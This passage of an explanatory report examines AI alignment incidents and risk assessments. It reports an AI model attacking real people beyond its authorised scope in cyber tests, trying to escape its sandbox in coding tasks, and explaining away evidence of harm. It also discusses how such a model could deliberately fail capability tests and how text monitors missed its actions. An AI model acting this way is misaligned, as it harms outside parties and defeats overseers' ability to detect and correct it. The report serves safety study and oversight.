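Mythos 5 also attacked real people and organisations in the institute's own cybersecurity tests in July, which deliberately allowed internet access. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the most severe run by adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's own summary of its earlier work. These additions suggested or stated that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

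Once the summary had about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample with all 16 additions. Even when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model probably engages in "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic found.

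They based this on the model's behaviour, answers and full written reasoning, so investigators could have discovered the main fault without examining activations. They did need access that normal customers don't get, including unsummarised reasoning and a model with its cyber safeguards off.

The two investigations were not fully independent, because the institute and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings. Both organisations have arranged for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to staff and confidential information for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR can extend that period. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026.

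### The hazard that the audit missed

Mythos 5's system card had rated the model's alignment risk "very low", and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Scanning activations on the same test inputs might also have missed the hazard.

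Anthropic has since added such an exercise, set on a simulated internet, to its tests. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages are not rates for real use, because the automated auditor actively tries to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise after release. In every run with a severe action, the model had also described at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct this time.

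In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful software to an outside target in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment. A sensible next experiment would be to suppress that suspicion by steering, as Anthropic did with earlier models.

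The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Probes from Anthropic's cyberattack filters flagged over 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts tested, but many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet. Such probes detect hacking, which was the assigned task, but not when it became unauthorised.

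An assessor who had accepted the July account would have recorded a different hazard from one who had read the September assessment.

| Field | Entry based on the July account | Entry based on the September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model attacks real systems because it mistakes them for part of an exercise | A model that cannot finish its task by permitted means explains away evidence of harm, or assumes it has permission, and continues |
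| Trigger | An error in the network configuration | An impossible task, unclear limits and a long run of earlier attempts |
| Next test | Check that the practice network is isolated | Use tasks with no permitted solution, and vary the evidence of realism and of authorisation separately |
| Safeguard | Isolate the network | Isolate the network, offer a way to give up, block unauthorised actions from outside the model, and train it to stop at legitimate obstacles |

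Some evidence supports the last safeguard. Anthropic left early versions of such training out of the final Mythos 5, partly over concerns that it made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale for biased reasoning, a version trained with more of it had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic still has not found a single root cause.

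Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. But it also tested coding tasks outside cybersecurity that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The company with the coding agent should therefore test what its agent does when a locked file makes a task impossible and the folder could be a disposable copy or a colleague's only copy. An agent with Mythos 5's fault might list the files and their owners, as the hazard log requires, and then argue that the owners were not real, so the company should use the list only alongside the log's other safeguards.

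## What weight do published risk assessments and rules give to internal evidence?

Developers use system cards to report the tests they ran on a model at release, and risk reports to argue for a conclusion about how much risk their models pose. Readers of a risk report can therefore see which evidence the conclusion depends on. Anthropic has published a series of risk reports since October 2025. Most of the evidence in them is behavioural, but internal evidence now helps support an assumption that much of the argument relies on.

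### From a pilot to regular reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) summarise the first risk report, which mainly covers Claude Opus 4 as of summer 2025. They judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not consider this sufficient, so they also analysed each of the most plausible routes to harm. They called it a "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a limit set in advance.

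An internal team and METR each reviewed the pilot and agreed with the level of risk, but both doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR (2025) lists the main kinds of public evidence, including capability tests, an alignment audit, trials with model organisms, the behaviour of released models, and safeguards. None of these categories is specific to model internals, although an audit can use tools that examine them. As a result of the pilot, Anthropic changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

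In early 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. Its argument starts with what Anthropic expected based on earlier models and training, then turns to the alignment assessment, Anthropic's own search for dangerous tendencies. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* opens with the same two claims. The Opus 4.6 report adds that the model could not undermine the assessment, and discusses evaluation awareness there.

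Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has separate sections on keeping secrets and on opaque reasoning, which is the ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and expected to need faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

Over the course of these reports, Anthropic gave more space to whether it would notice if a model had a dangerous tendency. Internal evidence is more relevant to that question than to most others in a risk report.

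### The argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly stronger model for internal use only. The report's section on misalignment considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying its own weights to outside computers.

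The section covers only harm that a model causes on purpose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz notes that the threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The company with the coding agent therefore can't use the rating to estimate how often the agent will delete a colleague's work.

Under Anthropic's definition, a computation inside the model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Anthropic adds that such an understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Scheming counts even if it happens within the calculation of a single token and the output looks harmless. Most of the available evidence, however, is about the model's behaviour rather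 than its internal computations.

Anthropic then sorts misalignment in two ways. It is known if there is reason to think it exists, and unknown otherwise. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for both to miss. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

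The total for the eight pathways is the sum over the three types in this table. Five of the report's eight claims set limits on the factors.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate limit | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
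| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model is low.

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, although Claim 1 does not itself limit any one factor. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if it would have seen a sign had there been any.

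### Where internal evidence enters

Anthropic supports Claim 1 mainly with behavioural tests, in which the models do badly at reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moments to misbehave. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and fail on purpose, but finds some reassurance in the report's evidence from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. If a model were failing deliberately, the descriptions might mention the test or the decision to fail.

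They might also miss it, so this evidence makes deliberate failure less likely but can't rule it out.

Internal evidence also bears on Claim 3.4, that the alignment assessment makes severe pervasive misalignment unlikely. As part of its case, Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the assessment. The relevant evidence for Mythos 5 is the steering experiment described earlier, in which severe misbehaviour remained rare even when the model's suspicion of being tested was suppressed. Without this experiment, Anthropic could still have counted how often the model mentioned a test, but it would have known less about how the model behaved when it suspected a test but didn't mention it.

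Mowshowitz doubts that the effect is only partial, and argues that evaluation awareness would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This objection is strong because an assessor needs to know how likely a misaligned model is to produce a clean result. Steering a mostly well-behaved model shows how much suspicion of being tested affects that model, but a misaligned one might have far more to hide.

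In one experiment, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any available means. The trained model cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when the researchers presented the task as a test for cheating. This framing had no significant effect on the snapshot before the training. The trained model still looked fairly well aligned in situations with no reward or grader, so an assessment that used only such situations could have passed it.

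The rest of Claim 3 depends on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, and its knowledge of how it trained the current ones. An assessor can judge most of this without examining the models' activations.

Claim 5 depends mainly on monitoring of text. For internal use that could lead to reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of them would happen where a monitor was looking, that the monitor would detect at least one, and that staff would then stop the harm. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that it detects at least one of 30 is

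1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

But a model that had found a way around the monitor could use the same method every time. In the worst case, the chance of detection over 30 attempts would be no higher than for one, so Claim 5 also depends on Claim 1.

The monitors are Claude models that read prompts, written reasoning and actions. One checks a quarter of the steps in which common coding agents might do something with a large effect. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, though in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then review about 50 cases a week by hand. Anthropic also discloses that graders saw the models' written reasoning during training, which put pressure on that reasoning. Such pressure makes text monitors less reliable and independent evidence from activations more useful.

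Anthropic plans to give internal evidence a larger role. Before its models reach the policy's threshold for automating AI research, it intends to have alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability, along with red-teaming of the audit methods.

### What would remain without it?

We use invented numbers to illustrate how much could depend on Claim 1. We set the harm of one catastrophe to 1 and multiply the three factors for each type of misalignment.

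| Type | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0020 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0012 |
| Total | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |

The risk is seven times higher if Claim 1 is false, because several factors get worse together. If behavioural tests leave a 10% chance that it is false, the overall estimate is

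0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0035 = 0.0008

A clean internal scan with a likelihood ratio of 0.67, as in the earlier example of a scan that tends to miss what the tests missed, would lower the chance that Claim 1 is false from 10% to 6.9%. The estimate would then fall to about 0.0007. Even if Claim 1 were certain to be true, the estimate would fall only to 0.0005. On these numbers, the conclusion would mostly hold without internal evidence.

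The loss would be greater if the behavioural tests were believable only because internal evidence suggested that the models were not failing them on purpose. If an assessor without this reassurance put the chance that Claim 1 is false at 30%, the estimate would be 0.0014, twice as high as with it. The real loss is probably somewhere in between, since Anthropic also has years of experience with similar models, but the published ratings are too coarse to show a difference of this size. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition.

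### A higher rating and its critics

Anthropic raised the overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Misbehaviour on real systems therefore prompted the change, rather than a scan result. When the report came out on 14 August, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

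Anthropic later admitted that its audit had given no warning of the fault behind the incidents. This counts most directly against Claim 4. The fault was what the report calls context-dependent misalignment, since it appeared when a task was impossible and there were mixed signs about whether it was real. Before this admission, Mowshowitz considered the arguments for Claim 4 weak because they rest mostly on past experience, and he saw no good reason to treat context-dependent misalignment as less dangerous than the pervasive kind.

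Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 6, because people have probably done little about misalignment they haven't noticed, and Claim 7, because ruling out eight pathways leaves open any that nobody thought of. After reading the arguments, Mowshowitz was somewhat less confident that the risk was low and inclined to call it "medium". But Mowshowitz also praises Anthropic for disclosing so much that it did not have to.

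Anthropic concedes part of this in the report's limitations. Covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believes, capabilities may change suddenly as models grow, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, and Claude shared Mowshowitz's concern that training may have fitted the models to the alignment assessment. Neither these limitations nor Claude's concern led Anthropic to change its claims, although it attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty.

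METR's first review of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the developer's written argument can test its logic, but they can't check whether a verbaliser's descriptions were representative or whether a probe raised false alarms.

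METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence in that section is mostly about what models can do. In one test, Model 2 found the causes of 62.8% of a set of past problems at Anthropic, compared with the 85% that Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. Internal evidence matters less here, but a model that could hide its abilities could lower this score, so the result still depends partly on Claim 1.

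### What other developers publish

Other developers mostly publish system cards and safety frameworks. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* says that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives considerably more evidence on loss of control, for instance about monitoring, than xAI's card for Grok 4.1. It rates Meta's report on its Muse Spark model higher in one respect, because Meta combined the evidence into an overall assessment.

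Redwood's main concern is misalignment that spreads through a deployment. Redwood largely agreed with Anthropic's analysis of this risk for Mythos Preview, but found that the analysis had not influenced the overall assessment. A scan before release could easily miss a problem that begins only when agents work together, so activations would be useful mainly as part of monitoring after release.

Safety frameworks set out what a developer will do if its models become more dangerous. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of written reasoning as a first safeguard against models that might deceive their developers. For models that can reason in ways this monitoring would miss, they left safeguards to further research. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework included sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its research categories, which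 do not carry the full set of commitments that apply to threats such as biological weapons.

Google and OpenAI have used model internals in other ways. Google has used probes to detect cyberattack requests, and OpenAI has studied emergent misalignment. A probe that supports a claim about a model's hidden tendencies would need stronger validation than one that filters requests, because nobody can confirm such a claim by reading the request.

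### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to running evaluations that are at least state of the art. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, simulations and model organisms. Interpretability is not among them, but a developer could still use it because the examples do not exclude other methods.

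If internal methods became part of the state of the art, the same wording could oblige signatories to use them. The blind tests described earlier don't yet strongly support this, since black-box tools often did better. The case is stronger when a model recognises that it is being tested.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and for evaluators to have appropriate access to the model. Charnock and colleagues, whose levels of access appeared in the first section, note that the code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. A developer could argue that a black-box interface is enough to test for dangerous knowledge, but it would be much harder to argue that it is enough to test a claim about hidden goals.

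US state laws regulate disclosure more than method. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Neither law requires a developer to examine activations or weights. California does count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Internal evidence could help a developer detect such deception, and a developer that never examines its models' internals might miss it and have nothing to report.

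Companies also write rules for themselves. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers what risk reports contain, how outside reviewers are chosen and what access they receive. Critics object that the company can rewrite these rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended earlier changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility in a public exchange in October.

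### Access for outside assessors

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have more than black-box access. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, study its internal computations, and retrain it to bring out abilities that prompting does not reveal. Documents and training data help them choose better tests. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that outside evaluators need to examine internals to uncover latent risks.

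In the auditing games described earlier, access to activations alone gave smaller and less consistent gains than access to training data or the ability to retrain the model. An assessor who can negotiate for only one kind of deeper access might do better to ask for one of those two.

The main objection is security, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access could leak them. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors could use the kind of interface described in the first section, work at a secure site, or accept legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes secure evaluation infrastructure among its priorities for risk assessment.

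Confidentiality is harder to solve technically, because a reviewer has to publish something. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also received raw chains of thought and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI, but its outline of the exercise does not mention activations.

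In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators examine the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says these evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot hold shares in the company.

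The first results show a drawback of this arrangement, because readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and the public could not tell which was right.

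Redactions can be less extensive than this. The public version of the report on Opus 4.6 had only five. In its second review of that report, METR (2026) judged them by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

After the cybersecurity incidents, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, made a more basic request for access. He asked Anthropic for its logs and for evidence beyond the transcripts about what its models believed. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had supplied neither the logs nor the results of its follow-up experiments. Anthropic had told Congress that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Casar called this claim "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". Anthropic published many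 of the experimental results later that month.

Outside checks matter more for internal evidence than for most behavioural evidence, because a customer can repeat many behavioural tests through the public interface but cannot rerun a probe or a verbaliser. A reviewer could run the developer's probe on transcripts the developer had not chosen, including known cases of the fault, and publish only the detection and false alarm rates. Readers could then judge how much weight to give a scan that finds no fault, and the published rates would reveal little that a competitor could use.
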